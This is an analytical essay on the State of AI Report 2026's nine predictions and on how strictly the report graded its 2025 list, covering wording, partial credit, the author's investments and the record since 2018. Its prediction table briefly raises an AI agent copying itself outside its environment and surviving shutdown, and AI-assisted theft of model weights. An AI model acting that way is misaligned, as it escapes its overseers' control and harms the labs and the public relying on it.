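# The State of AI Report 2026's predictions for the next twelve months

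## The report, its nine predictions and its grading rules

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck that surveys artificial intelligence (AI) research, industry, politics and safety. Nathan Benaich, the founder of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has published it since 2018. Each edition closes with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the authors grade publicly a year later. The ninth edition appeared on 8 October 2026 and makes nine predictions. It has 244 slides, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary for Korean users of the machine-learning software PyTorch.

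Benaich says on the report website's reference page, *State of AI Report*, that he wrote the first five editions with Ian Hogarth and has been the sole author since 2023. The decks credit more people. Four people signed the closing note of *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, Chalmers and colleagues, 2023), and *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) lists two authors. For the 2026 edition, Air Street advertised for a research assistant, offering up to $3,000 for about thirty days of work that included fact-checking and making charts. Benaich and a small team that changes from year to year therefore write and grade the predictions.

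### The nine predictions

The report's scorecard, a public web page that lists every prediction since 2018, gives each one a category. The table follows the order of the open predictions in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*. An AI agent is a system that takes actions with software tools to complete a task. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has all of them can run the model. A closed model is one whose developer does not share its weights.

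| No. | What has to happen | Decisive words | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A card network settles who pays when an agent's purchase goes wrong | "Visa or Mastercard"; "dispute rule that assigns liability" | Policy |
| 2 | An agent gets much better through work for customers | "halves its failure rate on new tasks"; "without a model upgrade" | Research |
| 3 | A US regulator or exchange blames small investors' agents for a strange share-price move | "attributes an abnormal stock move to correlated orders" | Industry |
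| 4 | Attackers relying mainly on AI rob a leading lab of a model | "complete weights of a closed frontier model" | Safety |
| 5 | A US state obliges businesses to deal with consumers' agents | "passes a law"; "accept cancellations and claims" | Policy |
| 6 | AI systems do better research on models than people do | "on equal time and compute, setting its agenda" | Research |
| 7 | An agent in use escapes and survives its own shutdown | "copies itself outside its environment" | Safety |
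| 8 | US labs sell or supply tools for defence against AI-driven attacks | "officially launch frontier cyberdefense products" | Safety |
| 9 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives | "AGI 2027" | Research |

The 2026 list has three predictions on safety, up from one in 2025. It has none on geopolitics or media, which had three and two predictions in 2025.

In his introduction to *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) gives reasons for three of the nine predictions. He regards the agent that halves its failure rate (prediction 2) as a practical measure of continual learning, which is learning that continues after a model's training ends. The contest between an AI team and human-led research (prediction 6) would help show whether models can have better "research taste" than the best researchers. By taste he means choosing experiments, recognising promising directions and knowing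 when to drop a familiar approach. On the cyberdefence products (prediction 8), he writes only that he sees no other way around the problem. Earlier in the essay, he describes a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The safeguards on commercial models blocked the company's forensic requests, so its investigators used a Chinese model with downloadable weights. He concludes from this that the leading developers must make defensive tools reliably available.

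These reasons explain why an event would matter or why somebody ought to bring it about, but give little indication of how likely it is. The scorecard doesn't assign probabilities to the nine predictions either. A forecaster who gives probabilities can later check whether the events rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Here, the grades count a long shot and a near-certainty the same, and readers can't tell which predictions Benaich considered more likely.

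### How the authors grade

State of AI Report (2026), a page on the report's own accuracy, sets out the rules for its predictions. Each prediction should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline so that it can be checked within about a year. The next edition grades it as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line justification. The authors promise never to edit a prediction's wording after publication or quietly revise a verdict.

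Of the nine predictions, only "AGI 2027" states a date; the other eight take their deadline from the list. Only the failure-rate prediction sets a numerical threshold. Several of the others do not need one, because the event either happens or does not, as with a state passing a law on consumers' agents. Undefined adjectives are more of a problem. The scorecard prints each prediction as a single sentence, without defining how large a share-price move must be to count as "abnormal" or which labs are "leading", so the graders will have to decide afterwards. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on how the list could be graded, Lee (2026) singles out the AGI prediction as the one that lacks a definition.

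The State of AI Report 2026 defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. It gives three ways this can happen: the predicted event occurs at the wrong size, the predicted trend comes through the wrong actor, or the world approaches a threshold without crossing it. By that definition, a new liability rule from American Express would presumably earn a partial for prediction 1, which names only Visa and Mastercard. The theft of some of a model's weights might also earn a partial for prediction 4, which requires the theft of all of them.

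The definition matters most for compound predictions, which require two or more separate things to happen. Lee writes that the report grades these on every condition, not just the easiest one. Benaich states the principle in his account of the previous edition, *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025). His example is a prediction that combined a retailer's share of sales through AI agents with an amount of advertising spending. He writes that preserving each part makes the scorecard "a test of the actual claim rather than a looser thematic match."

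One prediction from the same year, for example, said that local opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway certain elections in 2026. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that the opposition did become a major campaign issue, but its effect on November's results was still unknown at publication, so the authors graded the prediction a partial rather than a hit or a miss.

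Most of the new predictions are compound in this sense. Prediction 7 requires an agent to copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after somebody shuts down the original. The AI research team has to work autonomously, choose its own agenda, and beat its human-led rivals without using more time or computing power. Extra conditions quickly lower the odds of a full hit. If a prediction has three independent conditions, each with a 70% chance, all three come true only about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Real conditions often come true or fail together, which would raise that figure, but a list written this way will still tend to produce partials.

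The promise never to edit the wording has at least one recorded exception. In 2023 Benaich and colleagues predicted that a large AI company "acquires an inference-focused AI chip company", meaning a maker of chips for running trained models. When Benaich and Chalmers graded the prediction a year later, their deck gave the verb as "acquires or builds", and they marked it correct. Their evidence was that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was reportedly raising huge sums for the purpose and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were improving their own chips, but none of this is an acquisition. The scorecard still counts the prediction as a hit and prints the broader wording, with a bracketed note that the 2024 deck had broadened it. The authors deserve credit for the note, which lets readers find the change, but the natural grade on the original wording would have been a miss or at most a partial.

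The grades yield two rates. The strict hit rate counts only full hits, and the half-credit rate counts each partial as half a hit. For the 2025 list, with two hits, five partials and three misses, the sums are:

- Strict hit rate: 2 ÷ 10 = 20%.
- Half-credit rate: (2 + 5 × ½) ÷ 10 = 4.5 ÷ 10 = 45%.

The five partials account for the whole 25-point difference. State of AI Report's table of results by year lists the 45% under the heading "Accuracy" but does not show the 20%. The choice of rate mattered less a year earlier. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), the launch essay for the previous edition, gave the 2024 list a strict score of "5/10", and counting its two partials as half each would have raised that to six. Across all 69 predictions graded since 2018, the strict rate is 48% and the rate including partials is 57%.

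The new list has nine predictions, so each hit will add about 11 percentage points to both the strict and half-credit rates, and each partial will add between 5 and 6 points to the half-credit rate. Two hits would give a strict rate of 22%, slightly above the 2025 figure. Beating 45% with half credit would take the equivalent of four and a half hits, for example two hits and five partials again.

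The State of AI Report 2026 argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark for such figures, because most of its predictions concern events with a low base rate, meaning they seldom happen in an ordinary year. A forecaster could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, but nobody would learn anything from it. The argument is sound, but it would be stronger if the report estimated the probability of each event. Without those estimates, a low score could reflect either bold choices or poor judgement.

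### When the window closes

The State of AI Report 2026 gives two periods for its new predictions. Benaich's heading describes them as predictions "for 2027", but a few lines later he calls them predictions "for the next 12 months". The twelve months from publication end on 8 October 2027, while the calendar year ends on 31 December, so the two periods differ by nearly three months at each end. If two US labs launched cyberdefence products in November 2026, the launch would fall within the twelve months but before 2027. A theft of model weights in November 2027 would fall within the calendar year but after the twelve months had ended.

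Past practice suggests that the predictions cover the twelve months after publication. Benaich describes the 2025 predictions as made on 9 October 2025 "for the following twelve months", and their grading took account of an executive order that President Trump issued that December. Every edition since 2020 has come out in the first twelve days of October, and State of AI Report promises an assessment of the open predictions "in 2027". If the tenth edition also comes out in October, the predictions will be graded before the end of that year. The sensible working assumption is therefore a window from 8 October 2026 to the publication of that edition.

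Grading is less settled when an event could still happen after the State of AI Report's deadline. The report did not hold the data-centre prediction open until the votes were in. In 2024, too, it gave a partial to a prediction that the authorities would investigate an AI media company over misuse in that year's US election campaign, commenting that this had not happened yet "but there's still time". Under the published definition, a prediction is a miss if nothing has yet happened to support it. Of the new predictions, "AGI 2027" is the most exposed to the same treatment because it names the calendar year, so the report could again say in October 2027 that there was still time.

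### A forecaster who grades himself and invests in the field

Benaich makes the predictions, leads the team that grades them and invests in AI companies for a living. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, a guide to the website's contents, describes a firm that invests $500,000 to $10 million at a time in young companies in fields such as developer tools, biotechnology, security and defence. He is open about the overlap. In the 2026 essay he identifies Wayve, Black Forest Labs, Sereact and Odyssey as his investments when explaining his optimism about robots, and the 2023 and 2024 decks each include a slide that declares the authors' conflicts of interest and refers readers to the firm's list of holdings. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition, also noted that Benaich acknowledges conflicts, but called them "unspecified".

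The website nevertheless describes the report as independent, which Benaich explains as meaning that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. His own holdings could still influence it. An investor in security companies benefits commercially if people believe that AI-driven attacks will create demand for new defences, which is close to the subject of prediction 8. No start-up is named in the nine predictions, so a good grade would not directly advertise a company he partly owns. His holdings are more likely to affect which subjects he finds promising. Because the deck mixes evidence with an investor's first-person opinions, PyTorchKR marked each opinion as the author's in its summary.

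His interest in the grades themselves is simpler, since a better record makes the report more persuasive. No outside judge confirms the verdicts. The State of AI Report concedes that grading involves judgement, advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", and gives a reason for each verdict so that others can dispute it. Half of the grades for the 2025 list are partials. A sceptical reader can use the strict hit rate, which gives partials no credit, although even that rate counts the chip-company prediction of 2023 as a hit.

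## How the ten predictions of 2025 were graded

The grades for the 2025 predictions are the best available guide to how strictly Benaich and his team will judge the nine new ones. Readers can check those grades against the team's own criteria. Between publishing the ten predictions in October 2025 and grading them a year later, the team posted eight essays on the report's website that together cover the whole list. Each essay sets out resolution criteria, meaning the evidence that would make a prediction true or false.

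These criteria have less authority than the predictions because the authors wrote them partway through the year and had promised to preserve only the predictions' wording. Still, a gap between a grade and the criteria shows how the authors' standards changed once they knew the outcome. Six of the ten grades fit the criteria, two are clearly more generous, and two are doubtful.

| What had to happen | Published grade | Grade by the earlier criteria |
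|---|---|---|
| A major lab returns to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the US administration | Hit | Hit or partial |
| A Chinese lab overtakes the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard | Hit | Partial |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Partial | Partial |
| An AI-driven attack triggers a NATO or UN emergency debate | Partial | Partial or miss |
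| An AI film wins major audience praise and sparks a backlash | Partial | Partial |
| Opposition to data centres sweeps the US and sways certain 2026 elections | Partial | Partial |
| Trump issues an order against state AI laws, and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Partial | Miss |
| A retailer makes over 5% of online sales through agents, and advertising spending on agents reaches $5 billion | Miss | Miss |
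| A game generated in real time becomes the year's most-watched on Twitch | Miss | Miss |
| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | Miss | Miss |

Changing only the two clear cases would leave one hit, five partials and four misses. The strict hit rate would fall from 20% to 10%, and the half-credit rate from 45% to 35%. If the two doubtful cases also dropped a grade, there would be no hits and the half-credit rate would be 25%.

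### Hit: open weights to please Washington

The prediction said that a major lab would lean "back into" open-sourcing frontier models, the most capable of their time, to win over the Trump administration. Open-sourcing here means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* explained why a lab might want to do this. America's AI Action Plan, a government policy document, describes open-weight models as strategically valuable. A lab that publishes its weights gives up part of its technical lead but gains political favour and influence over which tools developers adopt.

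The prediction counted as a hit only if a "major frontier lab" released, or promised to release, a frontier or near-frontier model and explained its decision in terms of US competitiveness, access to policymakers or national AI strategy. The report ruled out gpt-oss, OpenAI's pair of open-weight models, because it came out in August 2025, before the prediction, and performed a tier below the frontier.

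The State of AI Report scorecard cites three companies as evidence. Poolside, a San Francisco company that makes models for programming, released the weights of Laguna M.1 and Laguna S 2.1. The chipmaker NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the New York start-up Reflection AI "committed to open weights". According to the entry, major labs also supported US advocacy for open weights.

None of the three is an obvious "major frontier lab". Benaich describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the scorecard cites no open model from any of them. Poolside (2026) concedes in its announcement of Laguna S 2.1 that the model is "not yet at the frontier". Poolside reports that Laguna scored 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working through a computer's command line. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 80.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna Max 82.5%. Nemotron 3 Ultra,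 a much larger model than Laguna, scored 56.4%. The State of AI Report never defined "near-frontier", so it is unclear whether a model 10 to 12 points behind qualifies.

Reflection's promise was not new either. The company was already presenting itself as America's open frontier lab when it raised $2 billion in October 2025, and the authors listed this among the signs they had seen before making the prediction. Its first model, Beam, arrived just within the year. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported the unveiling on 5 October. Beam's weights followed in mid-October, after the grades were out, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). Reflection does not fit the words "leans back", because a company's first model cannot be a return to an earlier practice.

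The evidence on motive is better, although the scorecard gives none. Jason Warner, one of Poolside's two chief executives, said in the announcement that the West needs open-weight models "it can trust, run, and build on". Poolside was addressing companies and governments as customers. Reflection's chief executive was doing the same in arguing that "the only way to own intelligence" is for it to be open, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*. Reflection already had deals with several US government agencies, according to Forlini (2026) in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. The clearest attempt at political persuasion was an open letter that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face signed in July. Air Street Press' *Poolside’s Laguna S 2.1* summarises the letter's case that open models strengthen security, speed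 up innovation and make countries less dependent on others. All this meets the essay's test of a competitiveness argument, but it does not show that any company published weights to win over the administration.

Air Street has a financial interest in part of this evidence. Air Street Capital lists Poolside among its investments, as well as Fern Labs, a start-up that Poolside has since bought. Reflection and NVIDIA are not on the list, though six holdings on it are unnamed. NVIDIA is a business partner that named Air Street as one of five investment firms joining its £2 billion commitment to British AI start-ups (NVIDIA, 2025). The scorecard entry cites Poolside as evidence for a good grade but does not mention that it is one of Benaich's own holdings.

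On balance, a partial would have been the better grade, since the report's definition of a partial covers predictions that got the trend right but the actor wrong. The hit is defensible only if NVIDIA counts as a major AI lab and Nemotron 3 Ultra as a near-frontier model. A similar question could arise in 2027 over the cyberdefence prediction, which doesn't specify which companies count as "US AI labs".

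### Hit: a Chinese model at the top of one board

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached first place in July 2026 on the WebDev board of Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. The WebDev board ranks models only on building websites and web applications. The State of AI Report 2026 counted this as a hit for the prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the US-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard". The prediction's examples of such leaderboards were LMArena (Arena's former name) and Artificial Analysis.

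Earlier in the year, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had set a higher standard, under which "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." The winning result had to cover broad ability, survive routine updates to the leaderboard and be strong enough to change how practitioners saw the field. At that point Chinese models had reached the top five of the overall LMArena ranking but had not taken and held first place.

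Kimi K3 did not meet this standard, and the authors nearly admit it in their one-line reason on the scorecard, which describes the result as a lead on "one major task leaderboard, not overall or sustained model supremacy". In October 2026, according to Benaich, Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Google led Arena's overall ranking. The prediction had given these two broad leaderboards as examples.

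The prediction's original wording partly supports grading it a hit. The wording was "a major leaderboard", and a reader who had never seen the essay could accept one of Arena's boards. But the prediction also required a Chinese lab to overtake the frontier, and it did not include the word "task", which appears in the scorecard's reason. A lead in web development alone approaches that threshold without crossing it, so "partial" is a better grade. If the new prediction that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research is graded the same way, a victory on one narrow research problem might be enough for a hit.

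### Partial: a discovery made by agents

For this prediction, agents had to make a "meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end", from the hypothesis through experiments and repeated attempts to the finished paper. Under the criteria in State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, people could choose the broad field and provide physical access to a laboratory, but they could not "quietly supply the central idea". The best proof that the discovery was meaningful would be an independent reproduction, validation by experts or acceptance by a serious scientific venue that knew of the agent's role. Acceptance at a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference, would show progress but would not be conclusive.

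The State of AI Report 2026 used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, as an example of results that fall just below the standard for a hit. The agent found a way to multiply certain 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since 1969, and a computer can check it. However, people had chosen the problem, written the program that scored the agent's attempts and decided that the answer mattered.

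The scorecard cites discoveries reported for Edison Scientific, Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine and Google's Gemini Co-Scientist, but grades the prediction as partial because "their significance was not broadly agreed". *Can AI discover new science?*, an earlier Air Street Press essay, shows how such disagreement arises. It describes Kosmos, an agent from FutureHouse, the research organisation that spun off Edison Scientific. In a run of about twelve hours, Kosmos reads some 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Independent reviewers found that the evidence supported 79.4% of its claims overall, but only around 60% of its hypotheses linking different fields, where novelty was most likely. In one run, it proposed a mechanism connecting an enzyme with how tumours cope with chemical stress. The reviewers accepted many of the steps but disagreed about whether the whole idea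 was new.

"Partial" is the right grade, but the scorecard's reason is incomplete because it covers only the dispute over significance. In their essay on the criteria, the authors had classed Google's co-scientist as a system that proposes ideas "inside a human-led loop". By that description, its discoveries failed the end-to-end condition, however significant they were.

The same gap appears in mathematics. Benaich reports that AI had solved nine problems in a collection of open problems kept by the research group Epoch AI, four autonomously and five with people. He says AI was solving problems that had "resisted professional researchers". Such results are hard to dismiss as insignificant, and a proof is easier to check than a claim about tumours, but the scorecard does not cite them. They share the weakness noted in the scorecard for AlphaEvolve, because mathematicians had already chosen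 the questions. A solved open problem is strong evidence of a meaningful discovery but weak evidence that an agent can decide what is worth discovering. The mathematical results therefore support a grade of "partial" more firmly than the scorecard's three examples do.

The Air Street Press essay also states that whether agents fulfilled the prediction that year was "almost beside the point", because success was "a matter of time". That is an odd remark for a forecaster, and elsewhere State of AI Report takes the opposite and better view that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast."

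### Partial: an emergency debate at the UN or NATO

For this prediction to come true, a cyberattack using deepfakes or agents had to trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations.

In November 2025, weeks after the prediction was published, Anthropic disclosed an attack that could plausibly have prompted an emergency debate. A group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, and the model had carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* records that letters from members of the US Congress and briefings for government agencies followed, but no emergency debate among countries. To count the prediction as correct, the paper required an urgent session of the UN Security Council in response to a specific attack, or NATO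 consultations like those under Article 4, which members use when one of them feels threatened. A scheduled debate on AI, like the one the Security Council held in September 2025 before the prediction was published, would not count.

The scorecard cites as evidence that AI risks "reached the UN Security Council on September 23", but acknowledges that no attack had been shown to trigger an emergency debate. A general discussion at the council is very close to what the prediction had excluded, and similar discussions were already happening before it was made. The attack that Anthropic disclosed would have been a stronger argument for a partial grade because it satisfied the first half of the prediction, but the scorecard does not mention it.

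The essay did not define a partial for this case. It called incidents that end in briefings and official statements "the nearest misses", which suggests that they were originally meant to count as misses. A miss would have been the more natural grade. The partial could matter for the new prediction about share prices, which also depends on a causal link. If a share moved strangely and a regulator separately warned about trading agents, this precedent could be used to justify half credit, even though nobody had connected the two.

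### Partial: an AI film that people like and resent

In September 2025, before the year's films came out, a UK studio presented Tilly Norwood, a wholly AI-generated performer. Within days the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected that the character came from a program trained on the work of real performers without permission or payment. But Norwood had no film and no audience. State of AI Report's *The Next AI Backlash Will Be Cultural* explained that the prediction needed both praise and backlash, because a work everybody hated would be a failure and one everybody accepted would cause no conflict.

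To meet the prediction, a film had to use AI materially, earn "real audience praise" and provoke a meaningful reaction from the public or the industry. Anger about a bad trailer would not be enough. The main test case was *Critterz*, an animated feature backed by OpenAI. Its makers were aiming for a premiere at Cannes in 2026 and had a budget of around $30 million, compared with $100 million or more for a typical studio animation.

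The scorecard relies on *Thanksgiving Day*, a short film made with AI, and does not mention *Critterz*. *Thanksgiving Day* won the public vote at Frame Forward, a festival for AI films, but the cinema chain AMC declined to show it after a backlash. The State of AI Report 2026 did not grade the prediction a full hit because "broad audience acclaim" had not been established.

This is a careful grade. AMC's refusal is good evidence of a backlash with consequences, but voters at an AI film festival are unlikely to represent audiences in general. A lenient grader could have used the essay's wording, called the vote "real" praise, and counted the prediction as correct. The grade was instead based on the prediction's stronger phrase, "major audience praise". The grading of Kimi K3's victory was less strict, though that victory was also confined to one specialised contest.

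### Partial: data centres and the November elections

One prediction was that "NIMBYism" ("not in my back yard"), here meaning local opposition to data centres, would take the US by storm and sway certain midterm or governors' elections in 2026. Data centres need land, water and a great deal of electricity, so residents may see the effects in their bills and surroundings. State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

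Elections in 2025 had given the idea some support. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger won the governor's race after promising to make data centres pay their fair share for power. In Georgia, two Democrats unseated members of the state's utility commission, each with more than 62% of the vote, after campaigns about power bills and demand from data centres. Opposition did not always stop construction. The city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 to reject a project linked to Amazon, but its developers pursued it through the county and a state regulator.

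By October 2026 the first half of the prediction had come true. Benaich cites a Gallup survey from March in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant there. The monitoring group Data Center Watch counted at least 45 projects, worth nearly $68 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter. Lawfare reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also introduced a bill to pause the construction of new data centres nationwide.

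The criteria for the second half were loose. A campaign advertisement, debate, poll, candidate platform or post-election analysis would count if it showed that an AI infrastructure project had "materially shaped" a race. Advertisements were easy to find. In Wisconsin the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, attacked his Democratic opponent for suggesting that the state could become the world's AI data hub, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But an advertisement shows only what a campaign thinks will move voters. The *State of AI Report 2026* rightly did not treat such material as proof that the issue had swayed an election, and graded the prediction a partial.

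According to the scorecard, critics of data centres had also won primaries. Those victories come closer to showing an effect on voters, but a primary only chooses a party's candidate, and the prediction was about the midterm and governors' elections. The grades came out almost four weeks before the vote on 3 November, so no result could yet show whether the issue had swayed a race.

The data-centre prediction was graded partial, but State of AI Report lists it first on its page of calls that it "got right".

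### Partial: Trump's order and the Supreme Court

The legal prediction, that Trump will issue an order "to ban state AI legislation that is found unconstitutional by SCOTUS" (the US Supreme Court), is ambiguous. The court could be striking down either the order or the state laws. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* makes clear that the prediction refers to the order.

Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025, two months after the prediction. Congress had refused to ban state AI laws for him that July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in federal court. It left alone state laws on child safety, data-centre permits and government purchasing. It fell short of the predicted order "to ban" legislation, since a president cannot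 erase a state statute.

The State of AI Report gave more exact criteria for this prediction than for any other. A hit required the Supreme Court to rule against the order or its main applications. Lower-court injunctions blocking the order, even temporarily, would "argue for a partial" grade. The prediction would count as a miss if the task force's lawsuits succeeded or did not reach the Supreme Court in time.

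The State of AI Report 2026 graded this prediction as partial. According to its scorecard, the order had targeted state laws through lawsuits and pressure on funding, but no matching Supreme Court decision had been identified. The scorecard cites no injunction or other lower-court ruling, and without one the outcome fits the authors' own description of a miss.

They could reply that the general definition of a partial still applies, because the prediction was right about the order and wrong about the court. But they wrote the essay after Trump had signed the order. They already knew that half of the prediction had broadly come true, and they still said a lack of progress in the courts would make it a miss. This is the clearest conflict between a grade and the criteria.

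It is also an important precedent because most of the new predictions have more than one condition. If meeting an early, relatively easy condition is enough for half credit, prediction 7 might get a partial grade for an agent that copied itself but stopped working when its operator shut down the original.

### The three misses

The shopping prediction had the most precise thresholds on the list. For it to come true, a major retailer had to report that AI agents completed more than 5% of its online sales (agentic checkout), and advertising spending on AI agents had to reach $5 billion. The review *The Year AI Went Industrial* had called the year's predictions mostly "matters of course", using the 5% figure as an example.

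The technology for agents to make purchases was arriving quickly. OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, beginning with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. With the payments company Stripe, it also published a standard that lets agents buy from other merchants. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* warns against confusing these launches, or AI's influence on shoppers, with completed purchases. The software company Salesforce attributed $262 billion of online holiday sales in 2025, about 20% of the world total, to the influence of AI and agents. That figure includes purchases people made themselves after asking a chatbot for advice. No major retailer had published a figure for purchases that agents completed.

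The authors therefore looked for a retailer's own statement, for example in its earnings, and a credible outside estimate of advertising spending, but found neither. The closest evidence on the scorecard is a report from the founder of a company called Instinct of about $1 billion in annual transactions. That total covers one company and doesn't measure any retailer's share of sales or advertising spending, so grading the prediction a miss was correct. Without exact numbers, a prediction that "agents will become an important sales channel" could easily have been graded a partial.

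The prediction about Twitch, a site where people watch others play video games live, was further from coming true. It required a game generated in real time to become the most-watched title of the year. The authors' essay on AI media specified that the generation had to be a central part of play, not a cheaper way to produce artwork beforehand. According to the scorecard, the five most-watched games between 1 January and 1 September were *League of Legends*, *Counter-Strike*, *GTA V*, *Valorant* and *World of Warcraft*. All five are established games, and none is generated in real time. The figures leave out the last four months of the year, but those months are unlikely to change the result because no such game was in the top five.

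"AI neutrality" was the hardest of the three misses to define. The prediction was that some countries, unable to build sovereign AI (AI capacity under their own control), would refuse to align with either the United States or China. In its launch essay for the 2025 edition, Air Street Press expected some nations to "just tap out and declare neutrality". The later criteria required a government or group of governments to formally adopt non-alignment in model access, cloud services, technical standards or purchases of computing power.

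Countries mostly kept spending instead. Benaich puts the pledges of selected sovereign AI programmes at about $138 billion, and NVIDIA reported more than $30 billion of revenue from such programmes in its 2026 financial year. Much of this money buys American chips, which may leave countries dependent on a foreign supplier, but such dependence is not a policy of neutrality. The scorecard records some discussion of neutral AI hubs but no new doctrine.

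The miss fits the criteria, but it seems inconsistent with the partial grade for the emergency debate. In both cases, people discussed the subject but the predicted official act did not follow. The State of AI Report 2026 gave half credit for discussion at the Security Council and none for discussion of neutral hubs.

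## The longer record and what outsiders expected

Air Street's 2025 list earned fewer full hits than any earlier list. Across the eight lists from 2018 to 2025, the State of AI Report counts 69 graded predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The strict rates in the table are calculated from each year's counts.

| List | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict | Half-credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
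| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The number of misses has stayed at three for four years. The 2025 list had three fewer hits and three more partials than the 2024 list, and all five of its partials were for predictions with more than one condition. The half-credit rate hides most of this change, since the 45% for 2025 is slightly better than the figure for 2018.

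The 2025 predictions most likely did worse than earlier ones because they were harder. Bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation. The State of AI Report had scored full hits on 31 of its first 59 predictions, or 53%. If each of the ten predictions of 2025 had independently had the same chance, two or fewer would have come true only about 4% of the time. Stricter grading is not a good explanation either, because the 2025 grades were on the whole generous.

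Some earlier lists also had advantages. The 2019 list, which has the best rate in the table, had fifteen months to come true. According to State of AI Report's *Full Reference for LLMs*, that edition came out on 28 June 2019 and the next one on 1 October 2020. A few old predictions said that little would change. The State of AI Report now dismisses such predictions as uninformative, but it predicted in 2019 that self-driving cars would remain largely at the research stage, in 2023 that global AI governance would make limited progress, and in 2024 that nobody would dent NVIDIA's position. All three were hits. Neither the 2025 list nor the new one includes a prediction of this kind.

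### Results by topic

In July 2026, before grading the 2025 list, the authors broke down their record by topic. The last column below adds the 2025 grades, using the scorecard's categories.

| Topic | Graded by July 2026 | Half-credit rate | Rate with 2025 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% | 68% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% | 64% |
| Biology | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Safety | 3 | 67% | 63% |
| Media | 3 | 67% | 50% |
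| Research | 16 | 63% | 64% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% | 38% |

The State of AI Report 2026 concludes that its authors are better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do within twelve months than what dealmakers and governments will do. The figures for investment and geopolitics fit that conclusion, but the policy figure does not, because policy predictions did slightly better than research predictions in July. With only four predictions in a category, a single grade can change its success rate by 25 percentage points.

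The new list has no predictions in the three weakest categories. Three of its predictions are about research, three about safety, two about policy and one about industry. The past rates for those topics imply a half-credit rate of about 64%, but they are a poor guide to the new predictions. The two past hits on safety were that a research institution would stop publishing key work and that investors would put more than $100 million into AI alignment organisations. Neither helps to estimate whether attackers will steal a frontier model or an agent will copy itself.

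### Early, or wrong?

The State of AI Report attributes most of its misses to timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion training one model also did not come true within its year, and was then, in the report's words, "overtaken by events".

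Other entries on the scorecard support this explanation. The State of AI Report 2021 predicted that Anthropic would become a "third pole" of AGI research, and the 2022 report marked the prediction a miss with the note "Not yet." Anthropic is now one of the three labs that Benaich places at the frontier.

Predicting something too early can also lead to several misses on the same idea. In a look back at the first editions, Air Street Press admits it "repeatedly predicted the demise" of some chip start-ups challenging NVIDIA, and adds that the expected consolidation had not happened yet. Such predictions missed in 2021 and 2022. The State of AI Report 2024 also predicted a break-out video game built around generative AI. That prediction failed, and the 2025 report made a considerably harder one, that such a game would be the most watched on Twitch.

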